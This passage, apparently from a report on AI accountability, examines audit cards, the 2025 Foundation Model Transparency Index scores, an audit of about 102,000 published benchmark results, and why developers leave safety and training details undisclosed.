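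These checks therefore make a company's report more credible, but to widely varying degrees. METR's work at Anthropic supports a fairly broad judgment about one kind of risk. Goodfire's work at OpenAI mostly serves OpenAI's own researchers, so it would support much less, even if its science were excellent. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the whole approach may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. As far as their published terms show, none of the agreements obliges a company to act on the assessors' findings.

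### Audit Cards

Readers can evaluate an audit only if the auditor reports the conditions of the work. *Audit Cards* (2025), by Staufer and colleagues, proposes a checklist of six subjects to report: who the auditors are, what they examined, how they examined it, what they had access to, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed their work. The checklist is meant to accompany model cards and system cards, and it can be used for any type of assessment.

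Suppose the hospital group hires an outside auditor to check the firm's test before it extends the trial. The card could look like this:

| Subject | The auditor's entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Two specialists in clinical software. The hospital group pays a fixed fee. One of the two worked for the firm until 2023. |
| Scope | Whether the firm's internal record supports its published results for version 2.1. The audit does not cover the original model or the nurses' procedure. |
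| Method | Recounted all 400 labels, ran the test again, and asked a senior doctor to judge the eight missed urgent messages |
| Access | Five days at the firm's office, with all test messages and the assistant, with and without the word rule. The firm declined to show its fine-tuning data. |
| Integrity | The firm had ten days to comment on a draft. It asked for two deletions. The auditor removed a patient's address and kept the number of test runs. |
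| Review | A third specialist, who did not visit the firm, checked the draft against the test logs |

The card shows the hospital group two reasons for caution that a verdict of "results confirmed" alone would have left out. One auditor has a past connection with the firm, and nobody has checked whether the same patients' messages appear in both the training and the test data. The group could ask for a different auditor or press the firm for the data.

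The auditors fill in the card themselves, so a dishonest auditor could omit the past job. A common standard makes omissions easier to spot. The AI Evaluator Forum has published one, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce has promised to use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If a company wants people to believe a favourable report, showing that it refused little may persuade them more than listing many tests.

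## How complete is what developers publish?

Purchasers choosing between models can compare developers' transparency using the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others build on. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 13 companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100.

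### How companies earn points

A company can earn one point for each of 100 indicators, which are questions about what it discloses. Thirty-four concern the data, computing and other resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and its tests, and 36 its use and effects after release. One indicator, for example, is whether the company publishes the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

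Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, with an answer for each indicator. The team wrote reports for six others from public sources, because it considered these companies too important to leave out. Even a careful search by experts overlooks some of what a company has published. When an AI agent searched the same sources, on average it found information the team had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found for eight.

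Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. They settled the other 138 by discussion and sent each company its provisional scores, which it could contest. On average, companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers, and their scores rose by 9.7 points.

This step corrects mistakes, but it also rewards companies for taking part. The seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Part of the gap exists because companies could reveal new information in their reports, while the researchers could use only public information. The companies that declined may also be more secretive. On six indicators that depend on public material, such as a change log, the seven averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

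A developer can earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. For example, a developer that does not know how much energy its training used can earn the point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that does.

### Three groups of companies

| Group | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| High | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 36 |
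| Low | Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 15 |

The overall average describes few of these companies well. Only Google and Amazon scored within five points of it.

The differences between subjects are just as large. These are some of the areas in the index:

| Area | Example of what companies should disclose | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | Its size and languages | 15% |
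| Usage data | How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing | Computation and energy used in training | 26% |
| Impact | Which products and organisations use the model | 29% |
| Sources of training data | The largest licensed sources | 31% |
| Risks | Results of risk tests done before release | 32% |
| Monitoring after release | How the company reports security incidents | 43% |
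| Acceptable use policy | What users may not do | 69% |
| Safeguards for companies that build on the model | Recommended defences against attacks | 75% |

Companies disclose most about rules and product guidance, which customers need anyway, and much less about what went into a model and what happens once people use it. No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Without such figures, a reader who learns of ten incidents can't tell whether they happened in a thousand uses or a billion.

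Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results with the model. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. Only IBM released enough material for outsiders to repeat its risk tests, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

The scores are also becoming dated, because they cover flagship models from May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and the companies responded before California's SB 53 took effect.

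### Did transparency really fall?

The average was 58 in 2024, 17 points higher than a year later, but it measured different things. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 are new and Wan and colleagues rewrote, split or merged the other 36. Some became stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point with a description as broad as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

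The set of companies scored also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI included for the first time. They averaged 21.5 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49, so they account for about half of the fall. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, mentions the new criteria, but the averages alone do not justify its title.

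The details that individual companies stopped disclosing are better evidence. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer gave the number, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part. The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024. Some important developers therefore became less open, but IBM and Writer improved considerably, and the size of the overall change is unknown.

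Different criteria can produce very different scores. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes an automated system in which language models score public documentation, with almost half the weight on safety evaluations and critical risks. The system gives xAI and Anthropic about 80% each, while the index gives them 14 and 46 respectively. The two projects looked at different model versions, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as xAI's. A vendor that advertises a "transparency score" should therefore name the index and the year, and a purchaser should look up the indicators that matter for its own decision.

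### An audit of 102,000 test results

The index covers whole companies. The best evidence on individual test scores comes from the Evaluation Cards system, which Reuel and colleagues used in June 2026 to audit 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organisations. The paper's abstract gives 101,843 results, but this is probably an older count, because the introduction, the findings and an appendix dated 4 June all give the higher number.

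The first measure is reproducibility, or whether someone else could repeat a test. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. Most tests have only two such settings: the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of AI agents also need an evaluation plan and its limits, and every record of such a test lacked both. In the 180 cases where the developer and an outside party both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

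Checking for only two settings is a lenient test, because a record that includes both may still omit other details that affect the score, such as the hardware. But a developer may have published a setting that is missing from the record, since the collection draws on leaderboards, testing software and community contributions. If a developer mentioned the temperature in a footnote to a system card and nobody copied it into the record, the audit would count it as missing. The 96.5% figure is therefore strong evidence that people who rely on public collections of scores can't repeat the tests, but weaker evidence about what developers have published.

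The second measure is the completeness of each benchmark's documentation, such as its purpose, scoring method and limitations. The median was 10.7%, or three of 28 fields, but much of this low figure reflects how the system collects information. Most of the fields come from automatically extracted benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, those with an extracted description were 93% complete and the rest 11%. Since two-thirds of all the benchmarks had no description, the median was bound to be low. Some may lack a description because their makers published little, and others because nobody had run the extraction on them, but the median doesn't distinguish between these causes.

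A score of 93% was effectively the maximum, because two of the 28 fields were empty for every benchmark. These were a link to a preregistered plan and a note on whether the benchmark is still maintained.

The third measure is how often more than one party has reported a model's results on a benchmark. Only one had done so in 98.2% of 49,865 cases, so readers usually can't check a score against a second report. The problem is smaller for well-known models and benchmarks. Nineteen organisations had reported results for GPT-5, and 41% of the 401 models with results on MMLU-Pro, a popular test of knowledge and reasoning, had them from at least two organisations.

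Where several parties had reported, Reuel and colleagues checked whether their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. The scores differed by that much in 7.2% of all these cases, but in 52% (94 of 181) of the groups where more than one organisation had a score on the same metric. The second figure is more useful, presumably because most of the other cases had no common metric.

Some of these disagreements may come from errors in matching names. When the team checked samples of 200, its software had matched 98.3% of model names correctly but only 77.4% of benchmark names. Treating one benchmark as two can make it look as if only one party reported a score, while merging two benchmarks can create a false disagreement. In the paper's example of divergence, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several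 sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

### AI agents and social effects

Many products have no safety documentation of their own, even if the models inside them do. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 widely used AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or updating customer records. They found none in 135 of 240 cases (56%). Twenty-five agents had no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and 23 had no public information about outside testing.

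Most of these agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish system cards, but only four agents had a system card of their own. Some developers mention a test without giving its results. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, disclosed that an outside company had tested its security by trying to break into its system, but did not disclose the methods or results.

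Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did not test the agents. They invited the companies to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Some blanks may therefore reflect documents that the team could not find or that the companies give only to customers.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines how much detail published evaluations give on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. (Three of the lead authors also led the Evaluation Cards project.) The researchers scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. A score of 0 meant that a report did not mention a subject, and 3 meant that it gave enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77,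 while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Only 8% of the developers' reports covered the working conditions of data workers.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The team found many of the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these seven subjects, so those studies were likely to cover them in detail, while a developer's release report has to cover other subjects too. Developers' low score is still informative on its own, as is the change within some companies. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early models but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release in the study.

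### Complete reports can still be wrong

None of these scores shows whether a company's statements are true or its models are safe. The transparency index awards points for disclosure, and the Evaluation Cards completeness measure covers only documentation. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues did not assess whether the reported evaluations were sound. The hospital's software firm could fill in every field honestly while its assistant still missed one urgent message in five. It would get the same marks for completeness if it invented better results.

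A low score does not show that a model is dangerous either. In a small audit of 14 image and video generators, *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) found that several popular ones, including Midjourney, had no public model card. It warns that this does not prove the companies have no safeguards against images of child abuse.

Reuel and colleagues give no grades or pass marks, to discourage misleading claims about completeness. But a published ranking gives companies a reason to disclose more. Some companies did publish new information for the transparency index, for example on how they protect their models from theft. Companies can also learn to write for the scorers, however. Almost every answer from IBM, which came first, followed the format of the examples that the researchers had supplied. The shared format makes IBM's report easier to compare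 with others, but not more reliable in its contents.

### Why do developers leave so much out?

Companies often cite competition as a reason for withholding details. In its answers to the index, Google argued that exact figures for computing, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers. This is plausible for the most expensive models, and developers were most secretive about the models that probably used the most computing. IBM and Writer disclosed their training costs, which were only about $10 million and $7–8 million respectively. But competition is a poor reason for omitting the temperature setting used in a test, because a rival would learn almost nothing from it about how to build the model.

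Legal caution better explains why developers stay silent about training data. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over copyright, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A published list of sources could help future claimants. Companies may also hesitate to publish risk tests because a harmed customer could use the results in court to show that the developer knew of the danger. This fits the finding that companies publish tests of capabilities much more often than tests of risks, although capability scores also help to sell the product. Some developers also withhold information to protect their reputations. One told Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies reported nothing.

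The effort required is a weaker explanation for incomplete disclosure by the large companies. AI21 Labs and Writer are far smaller than Google or Meta but scored much higher on the index, and recording a setting that the testing software already contains takes little effort. However, one company declined to take part in the index because its staff were too busy, and some subjects, such as privacy, lack reliable methods of measurement.

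The evidence is mixed on whether customer demand leads developers to publish more. Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points in the index, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of a model's risks. However, there were only four such companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. The pattern was reversed among AI agents, where products for businesses lacked information on 66% of the safety entries, compared with 44% for chat products. Developers of the business products may share more under contract, as the hospital's firm does, or their customers may be content with security certificates.

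*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the number of times a model has been downloaded does not predict how complete its governance documentation is. Who developed the model is a better predictor of whether its card mentions safety.

External pressures can't fully explain what companies disclose, because companies under similar pressures behave very differently. IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Much depends on how much a company's managers value disclosure. One developer interviewed by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues said evaluations of social effects often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results, "or if regulation forces us".
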